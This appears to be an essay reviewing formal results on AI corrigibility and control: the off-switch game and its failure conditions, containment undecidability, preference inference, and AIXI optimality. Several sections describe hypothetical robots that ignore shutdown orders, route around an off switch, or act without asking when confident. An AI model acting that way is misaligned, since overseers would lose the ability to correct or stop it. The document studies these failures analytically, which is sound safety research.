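Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human rational if she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. They prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the other two options, and that it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

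To see why, consider any value of U. If U is positive, the human allows the action, so deferring yields U, the same as acting and more than switching off. If U is negative, she stops the robot, so deferring yields 0, the same as switching off and more than acting. Deferring therefore matches the better alternative in every case, so its average payoff is at least as high as that of acting or switching off.

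Suppose the action is worth 10 or −6 with equal probability.

| Option | If the action is worth 10 | If the action is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The proof also holds for a very confident robot, but the advantage of deferring shrinks. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 10 and sees a 1% chance that it is worth −6, acting has an expected value of 9.84 and deferring has one of 9.9.

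The human's answer has to depend on U. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would yield 1, half of what acting yields. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by comparing the human with lightning. A robot has no reason to let lightning switch it off, because a strike carries no information about whether the robot's plan was good.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because a toddler can hardly tell whether the car is driving badly.

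If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring yields

½ × 10 × (1 − e) + ½ × (−6) × e = 5 − 8e.

Acting yields 2, so the robot does better to act once e is above 0.375.

This threshold depends on two numbers. The action's expected gain is the probability that it is good times its average value when good, which is 5 here. Its expected loss is the probability that it is bad times the average harm, which is 3. If acting is better than switching off, deferring is better still as long as

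e < expected loss / (expected gain + expected loss).

For the robot that is 99% sure, the expected loss is only 0.06, and the threshold falls to about 0.6%. A robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to defer to anyone who might refuse by mistake.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any beliefs about U and for different human error rates on good and bad actions. Only wrongful refusals give the robot a reason to bypass the human. If she approves bad actions at rate e but never refuses good ones, deferring yields 5 − 3e, which is never below the 2 that the robot gets by acting without asking. If she makes only the opposite mistake, deferring yields 5 − 5e, which falls below 2 when e is above 0.6. The last line of the main theorem, as printed, multiplies the loss by the wrong probability, which would make deferring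 to a perfect human worth only 2 in this example, but the proof has the correct formula.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human whose probability of allowing the action rises smoothly with U. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

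σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which her probability of approval rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of her answer depending on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if the switch went off at random with probability C.

### When the robot's model is wrong

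So far the robot has had the right possible values for U. Suppose instead that a programmer drops a minus sign, so the robot believes the action is worth either 10 or 6 when it is really worth either 10 or −6. The robot expects 8 from acting and 8 from deferring to a perfect human, who it believes would always approve. If it thinks she might make even a rare mistake, it expects less from deferring, so it acts. The real average is then 2, instead of the 5 it would get by deferring to a perfect human. If she objects, the robot concludes that she is mistaken.

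Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through errors of this kind. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. In a tenth of cases its reward function has a sign error, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. Half of those cases end in a loss of 50, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. No case yields more than 2, so the human can expect to lose overall whatever she does. Letting her order a shutdown after the risky choice but before the loss doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the order.

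Carey compares this with a robot whose designers have hard-coded it to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. The human gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But the expected loss returns if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button. A large reward for shutting down makes properly working robots shut down too. Designers could instead set the reward to exactly what the robot expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

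Testing the model may not reveal the error either. Under one proposal, the robot follows orders for a while and checks how well its model predicts them before relying on the model. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one. Because the two look the same to the robot, the human's choice always matches its prediction, so it passes the test and then always performs the worse action.

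In all these cases, the robot may be uncertain about many things but not about the one that matters. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a joke example in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask which colour people prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

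Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. One response, in the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, is that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That's true, but an off switch is supposed to help when people have made mistakes elsewhere in the system, so it's reasonable to hold it to a higher standard.

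### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, a rational human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) separates being rational from being informed. In this version, the human makes the best decision she can with what she knows, but the AI assistant may know things she doesn't.

In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a human's computer. The human knows which of two versions of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

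| Human's system | Result of running legacy code | Result of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human doesn't know which kind of code she is approving. With version 1.0, running the code yields −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it yields 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

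They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still agrees only if the version is 2.0, and the average rises to 7/4. The assistant sometimes bypasses her even though it shares her goals and has an accurate model, and she is perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues also prove a positive result that extends the original theorem. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, there is an optimal arrangement in which the assistant always defers, even if she doesn't know everything. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is an optimal arrangement in which it never needs to defer.

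The assistant can defer less when the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best arrangement is for it to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. She can then infer which type it has from the fact that it asked, and this is more useful to her now that she knows the exact version. Garber and colleagues show that telling the assistant less can also make it defer less.

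The most surprising finding is that letting the assistant send more messages can reduce deference. Suppose, for example, that there are four kinds of computer and three programs, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The human knows the computer and the assistant knows the program.

| Computer | Program P | Program Q | Program R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 4 |
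| 3 | 3 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the assistant can only ask "shall I run it?", it does best to ask every time. The human refuses on computer 1 and agrees on the others, which gives a total of 21 over the twelve cases. If the assistant ran P without asking, the total would be 20.

Now suppose the assistant can add one of two signals to its question. If it still asks about every program, one signal has to stand for two programs, and the best total is 26. If it runs P without asking, the human can tell from the signal whether the program is Q or R, and the total is 28, so the assistant stops asking about P. With a third signal it can identify every program, so asking every time is best again, with a total of 29.

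Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it has enough messages to report everything it observes. They also show that when it has fewer, one more message can take it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

One could object that bypassing the human is harmless here, because these assistants do it only when it gives her a better result on average. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything a person cares about, including perhaps her wish to be asked. They also say they don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice. Their results show that giving the human more information doesn't always make a robot more deferential, though it may still usually do so.

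### When asking has a cost or the game goes on

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examine three assumptions: that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that she loses nothing by giving feedback. They find that small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that doesn't defer.

In the game with values of 10 and −6, deferring is worth 3 more than acting, so the robot stops asking if each question lowers the payoff by more than 3. The robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.06 by deferring, so even a trivial loss is enough to stop it asking. Repetition could therefore matter, because a robot that has asked similar questions many times may become so confident of the answers that asking is no longer worth a few seconds of somebody's attention.

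The robot may also have another source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model it can learn about U only from the human's decision. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring yields 4.2, while a robot that could disable its switch and then learn U from a perfectly reliable source would get 5.

### When the robot doesn't value learning, or can't trust what it learns

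Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision foreseeably worse. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions both the assumptions of that result and the comparison.

The standard proof, by I. J. Good, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the usual rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Neth points out that designers may want agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or agents that use ranges of probabilities when the evidence is too thin for exact ones. Both kinds sometimes prefer not to learn. An agent may also have good reason to doubt that it will update correctly, because exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable. Neth argues that for any such doubt, there is some situation in which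 the agent maximises expected utility by refusing free information.

These doubts are more of a problem for Good's theorem than for the original game. In the game, deferring to a perfect human is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U turns out to be, so even a robot that cares only about the worst case has no reason to avoid deferring. The robot also doesn't need to update its beliefs if the human's decision takes effect automatically.

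The doubts become serious once the human can make mistakes, or once the robot makes its own decision after hearing her answer. Suppose a robot can turn on a sprinkler, which causes 6 units of water damage whether or not there is a fire. The chance of a fire is 10%, and an unchecked fire causes 100 units of damage. If the human answers wrongly 1% of the time, the expected damage is about 0.75 units if the robot defers to her and 6 if it acts without asking. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore asks first. A robot that considers only the worst case turns the sprinkler on without asking, because the human might wrongly refuse during a fire, which would result in 100 units of damage.

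Neth's other objection is that the robot may not learn what the human prefers. It may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose it is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel, and it estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 40 on average. Deferring yields 40.5 on average if her answer is always accurate, and 40.5 − 41ε if it is misleading with probability ε, so the robot books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

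The arithmetic is the same as for a human who makes mistakes, but Neth uses it to show that learning and deferring are different. If the human's answers are misleading 2% of the time, the robot would book the hotel even after hearing her refuse. The robot calculates that obeying her would do harm even though listening to her does none, so an agent can meet all of Good's conditions and still not defer.

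Watching what people do may not solve the problem either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes how an action that suits more than one goal limits what a robot can infer. Suppose one café serves coffee and cake, and another serves only cake. If the robot initially thinks a person is equally likely to want coffee or cake, seeing her enter the first café raises the probability of coffee only to two thirds, even if she never makes mistakes.

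Neth accepts that a robot with good reason to think the human is mistaken shouldn't defer, provided the robot's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the robot's uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the right reward function. If deference depends on the initial probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth uses an example from Stuart Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident enough that people would approve carries out the plan without asking.

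### The theorem with its conditions written in

With the conditions these critics identified, the theorem is roughly as follows. A human and a robot have the same payoffs and face one decision about one action. The human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and she allows the action exactly when her information makes it at least as good as doing nothing. The robot receives her answer correctly and follows it, and asking her does not reduce the payoff. Under these conditions, always deferring is at least as good on average as any other policy. The robot will choose to defer if it maximises expected utility, believes these conditions hold, and thinks her information might favour either answer.

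The robot's probabilities for U can be inaccurate, as long as they give both answers a nonzero probability. The dropped minus sign prevented this.

The theorem refutes the claim that every agent with a goal has an incentive to disable its off switch, though it can look trivial when stated this fully. A robot obviously has no reason to stop the human if it wants what she wants and believes she will decide at least as well as it would.

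Defenders can also answer that the theorem identifies what a designer must secure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's incentive to defer to a person comes from its uncertainty about her preferences, together with the assumption that she is good at acting on them. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Uncertainty beyond that level made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

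Neth replies that assumptions strong enough to prove something interesting may not hold for real agents, and that little can be proved from weaker assumptions that hold for more of them. The defenders' answer seems right to me for ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging how much somebody would like a hotel. It is less convincing for a last-resort switch, because many of the failures that would make people use it, such as a faulty reward function, also violate the theorem's conditions.

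Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and think that a nearly corrigible robot might still avoid the most catastrophic outcomes. The formula for the error threshold gives this some support. The robot that is 99% sure its action is worth 10 tolerates an error rate of 0.6% if the bad case is worth −6, but about 34% if the bad case is worth −500. So a robot has more reason to ask when it recognises that it might do great harm, but this doesn't help if its model leaves that possibility out.

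Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead builds deference into the agent's goals. The agent has five utilities, including ones for deferring, keeping the switch available and telling the truth, and the safety utilities take priority over task reward. Nayebi claims to prove corrigibility, including with private information and over more than one round. A robot's confidence that its action is good should then no longer give it a reason to bypass the human, but someone still has to show that a trained system has goals with this structure.

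## Impossibility results and how far they reach

Nayebi's approach requires somebody to show that a trained system really has the goals its designers intended. Some researchers argue that nobody can show this for advanced AI, and they cite theorems about what no computer program can decide. Most of these proofs are short and correct, so critics focus on which cases the theorems cover. A proof that no single method works in every case is compatible with each case having a method that works, and it leaves open whether some method works in the cases people need.

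### From the halting problem to the harming problem

The best-known argument of this kind is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve it correctly for every program and input.

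Alfonseca and colleagues define the harming problem as deciding, for any program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm humans. They prove that it is undecidable too:

1. Suppose an algorithm called Harm gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if that run ever ends, does something harmful.
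3. The new program harms humans exactly when T stops on I.
4. Running Harm on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The same method works for almost any property of what a program computes. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program has such a property, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

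### What "containment" means in the theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The quoted condition makes the definition very demanding. Suppose a checker spends an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless and approves the program only if it finds one. If its definition of harm is right, this checker never approves a harmful program. But it will refuse some harmless programs, so it doesn't count as a solution and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

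The researchers partly acknowledge this. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), claims that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 version narrows the claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate solutions remain possible, at best with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. These errors can all be wrongful refusals, as the cautious checker shows. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many useful programs the checker refuses, which the theorem does not quantify.

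Public accounts overstated the theorem. IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible".

### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

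For every checker, there is a program that the checker gets wrong, but this doesn't mean that some program defeats every checker. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) contains a theorem of the same form: for any checker, there is some truth it fails to verify. A different checker might verify that truth. CSER's reply, however, doesn't guarantee a proof for every program. Some programs run forever even though a given proof system can't prove that they do, so designers have to choose programs whose safety they can prove.

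Alfonseca and colleagues give the busy beaver as an example of a hard case. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. In 2021 nobody knew for certain which machine with five internal states was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates appeared to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops, with the whole proof checked in the proof assistant Coq. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. So people can settle whether each machine in a finite class stops, even though no algorithm can do so for all machines. But these machines are tiny compared with any AI system, and this was the first new busy beaver value found in over 40 years.

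Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that checking a superintelligence would be even harder, because it could have arbitrarily many states. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. A program that prints a billion fixed messages is much larger than a five-state machine but much easier to understand.

### Does a superintelligence have to run every program?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that a program can be chosen in advance. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program, and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, choosing the machine in advance doesn't help if it will run whatever program its input contains and act on the result. They argue that proofs of correctness have worked for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty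 and climate change couldn't be restricted in that way.

CSER denies the bridging premise that a very capable system must run arbitrary subroutines to solve the problems people face. Those problems aren't arbitrary, so a system might be able to solve them without running arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

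A machine can be as expressive as any computer and still be unpredictable only in a way that doesn't matter. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But suppose a machine runs any program we give it, and its only possible action is to light a green lamp when the program ends. No algorithm can predict in every case whether the lamp will light, but we know that the machine won't hurt anybody.

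A defender can fairly answer that nobody would build a superintelligence just to light a lamp. A useful system will act in many ways, and its actions will depend on complicated calculations. How far designers can limit that dependence is an engineering question. CSER also accepts that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees in practice, and it considers this a great potential source of risk.

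### Building machines that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems with guarantees from the start instead of checking finished ones. Designers begin with a finite set of components that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it is aligned.

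Melo and colleagues represent human values as a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Their simplest construction is a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a default output that the judge accepts. As long as the system always produces an output, the judge will accept everything that leaves the filter. The construction doesn't require a general test for whether a program is aligned.

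The filter doesn't work if the system never finishes, because the judge then has nothing to evaluate. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes. But *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, notes that an agent may call a language model in a loop that isn't guaranteed to end. Its remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

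The same version claims that alignment becomes decidable once a system is certain to halt, but this needs an added restriction. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, and gives a harmful output if T has stopped by then and a harmless one if it hasn't. It halts on every input, but it is harmless on every input only if T runs forever, so a general test would again solve the halting problem. Setting the same step limit for every input makes alignment decidable, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input, and we could in principle try every case.

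Trying every case is rarely practical. An input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰ possible values, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the filter avoids it by checking only the outputs that occur.

The most important assumption Melo and colleagues make is that somebody has already written the judge, a program that correctly decides which outputs are acceptable. They recognise that this is the main difficulty in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues asked about harm in the world, but the judge checks only an input and an output, so it might approve, one at a time, a hundred emails that together amount to a fraud. The construction also requires an acceptable default for every input, and doing nothing may not be acceptable for a system that is landing an aircraft.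 Melo and colleagues therefore refute the claim that undecidability rules out building a provably aligned system, but only relative to such a judge, which nobody has.

### Hardness results for finite systems

Real computers have finite memory, so any exact question about their behaviour is decidable in principle. Recent impossibility claims therefore also rely on results about how long it would take to compute an answer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that the safety of a fixed finite system is decidable, but argues that deciding it is intractable in the worst case.

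That argument also starts from a single machine and a single alignment property. But a single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", answers it correctly, even if we don't know which. Intractability results also concern families of questions that grow without limit. They are a reason to expect difficulty with a particular machine, but whether it arises depends on how the machine was built.

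*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) combines results of both kinds. It cites a proof by Agarwal that deciding whether a system meets a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. "NP-hard" means roughly that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The paper also cites Alfonseca and colleagues for the claim that no monitor can always decide, while a system is running, whether an action will cause harm.

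The published replies by CSER and by Melo and colleagues also apply to this newer argument. NP-hardness concerns worst-case networks, and designers can avoid some of them. For example, Melo and colleagues describe a network whose last step forces its output to lie between 0 and 1. We can prove from that step alone that the output never exceeds 1, however complicated the rest of the network is. A monitor can also block every action that it fails to clear within a second, so that it always reaches a decision, though it will block some harmless actions.

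These replies work best for properties that are easy to state, but nobody knows how to add a last step that makes a network honest. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* concedes that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and denies only that solving them gives general guarantees. Its stronger argument is that people train systems on imperfect proxies for what they want, which would remain a problem even if every question about programs were decidable.

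### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Proxies would matter less if a machine could work out what people want by watching them. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and it usually assumes that people choose the best option for themselves, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both what somebody wants and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behaviour isn't enough to tell the two apart.

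They describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. If a woman makes tea every morning although she could make coffee, at least three such descriptions fit her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | tea |
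| Indifferent: makes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | tea |

A robot that wanted to help her would buy more tea under the first description, throw the tea away under the second, and have no reason to do either under the third. More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Asking her wouldn't help either, since her answers are part of her behaviour, and an anti-rational or indifferent planner can account for them too.

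Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. A robot that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee a good result. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if the robot must serve someone tea or coffee and knows nothing about which they prefer, it can limit its expected loss to half the maximum by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee a smaller loss.

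### Why simplicity does not choose between them

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The shortest description of a planner and reward that fits the woman's behaviour also gives her policy, which is the result of applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, a short program can build a planner that ignores the reward and always follows the policy. Another short program can build a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, along with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. These artificial descriptions are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Adding two minus signs to any sensible description reverses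 both the planner and the reward, so the reversed description is about equally simple.

The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these conversions are short. Someone could design a language that gives the correct description the shortest possible encoding, but they would need to know that description first.

Descriptions that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a description's weight for each additional bit, so a description that is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. Simplicity could then favour one sign quite strongly. But nothing ensures that this is the right sign, because the sign it favours might depend on whether "highest" or "lowest" is shorter to write in the chosen language.

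Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description of a person is much more complex than the artificial ones, so that simplicity would count against it. Their evidence is that human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a sensible description has to specify the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. The conjecture is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann have proved only that simplicity can't rule out the artificial descriptions.

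They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the artificial descriptions. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the indifferent planner with no reward, but using one artificial description in some situations and another in the rest gets around this requirement.

### What modest assumptions about people can settle

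The theorem covers every logically possible planner, including one that always tries to fail. To help actual people, we don't need to consider that planner. We could assume, for example, that people who pull their hand off a hot stove dislike being burned, and that they make decisions about drinks in roughly the same way as decisions about stoves. Together these assumptions rule out the anti-rational tea drinker.

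Armstrong and Mindermann agree, writing that their result is "no reason for despair", and recommend looking for a small set of *normative assumptions* about what people want and how rational they are. People often reach the same conclusions about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

Such modest assumptions are enough to determine whether someone likes tea, but not to resolve harder cases. Suppose a man offers 30 dollars for a box of chocolates, but would have offered 20 if his social security number had ended in lower digits. He is mostly rational on any sensible description, but he values the chocolates at 30 dollars on one description and at 20 on another. A robot that shops for him needs to know which is right, and the assumption about stoves does not help it decide.

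Evidence about how somebody reaches a decision might reveal more about what they want. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in the game, although her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds of the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be relying on his confidence. If we could read the program she follows, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's confidence. The theorem doesn't cover this evidence, because it assumes that the robot knows only Alice's behaviour. But we would still have to work out which part of the program represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that is also a difficult problem for a human brain's program.

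So the reply succeeds against the claim that machines can't learn what people want, but it doesn't show that a machine could learn this from behaviour without anyone telling it what counts as a mistake. Neth made a similar point about the robot's initial probabilities in the off-switch game.

### AIXI and a standard that every agent meets

Some negative theorems are criticisms of earlier positive ones. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, updates these weights as it learns, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but researchers have treated it as a model of ideal intelligence, partly because of proofs that it is optimal.

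One such theorem is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal.

An agent that always presses the left button shows why. If a rival does better in some environment, then at some point there, after the same history, the agent presses left and the rival presses right. A computer program can produce another environment that repeats this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever after a left press, or 0 forever after a right press. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as the agent in every environment. The same construction works for any policy and any rival.

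Hutter's theorem covers so many environments that every policy is the best in at least one of them. The theorem is therefore as true of an agent that does nothing as it is of AIXI. Restricting the class of environments may not help much, because Leike and Hutter's special environment needs only finitely many states.

### An arbitrary choice of machine

Another standard, the Legg–Hutter intelligence score, does distinguish between agents. It is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on those with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs it. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the score. This result is close to true by definition, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions that one could regard AIXI as "optimal by construction".

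Leike and Hutter use what they call a *dogmatic prior* to show how much the choice of reference machine matters. For any computable policy, however foolish, they choose a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever once it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it never learns that deviating would not actually end its rewards.

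Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives about 99% of the weight to this environment, where deviating earns nothing. The agent then expects at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it obeys if it expects more than that from obeying. For example, suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and gets 1 for each correct answer. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it gets only a third of them right, although it could get half right by guessing.

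Such an agent has the highest possible intelligence score under one reference machine and close to the lowest under another. Under some machines, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, under which every policy is equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

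A critic can also question how far these results reach, because they prove only that some reference machines are bad. A defender of AIXI could say that nobody would choose a machine with a built-in threat, and Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural. The defender then has to define "natural". One proposal requires that the machine and some ordinary computer can each run the other's programs with only a short translation. But the dogmatic machine in this example meets that requirement if the foolish policy is simple. It needs only seven additional bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, and the translation in the other direction is then also short. Somebody also has to decide which computer is ordinary.

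Bad machines matter more here than unpredictable programs did for containment. A designer who wants one safe program can ignore the unpredictable ones, but AIXI's defenders wanted a standard of intelligence that didn't depend on an arbitrary choice, and one bad machine is enough to show that their standard depends on one. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of power is even weakly convergent works similarly, since each ranking fails if a single permitted distribution of goals contradicts it.

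The choice of machine matters less for an agent that only predicts. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the agent sees the correct answer whatever it predicted. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own choices, so a bad initial belief can prevent it from ever collecting evidence against that belief. One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, which predicts bits well under any prior because threats about the distant future don't affect it.

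The natural remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random, weighted by how probable it currently considers each one, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter discuss another agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because its performance is compared with the best it can still do, which may be very little once it can't get out. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for a general agent would be.

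## What tests and observations of AI systems can show about a theorem

No computer can run AIXI, but people can test trained AI systems. A test can show whether a system meets one of a theorem's assumptions, or whether the system behaves as someone applying the theorem would predict. It cannot refute a theorem that has a valid proof.

Suppose a company trains a hundred machines and puts each in front of the two doors. If 67 go right, the result matches the four assignments in six, but the machines could have gone right because the company wanted machines that make tea. If 95 go left, the theorem is still true and the bridging premise is false, but we don't know which part of the premise failed. The machines' goals may not resemble a random draw, or the machines may be impatient or bad at choosing doors. Researchers would have to test these assumptions one at a time, for example by offering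 the machines rewards at different delays.

### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Most of the power-seeking theorems assume an agent whose choices fit a utility or reward function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt gave a model two of these and told it to answer A or B. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders. The 124,750 possible pairs were too many to ask about, so a program concentrated on pairs where the model's preference was still unclear.

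They then treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². On this account, the probability that the model picks x over y is

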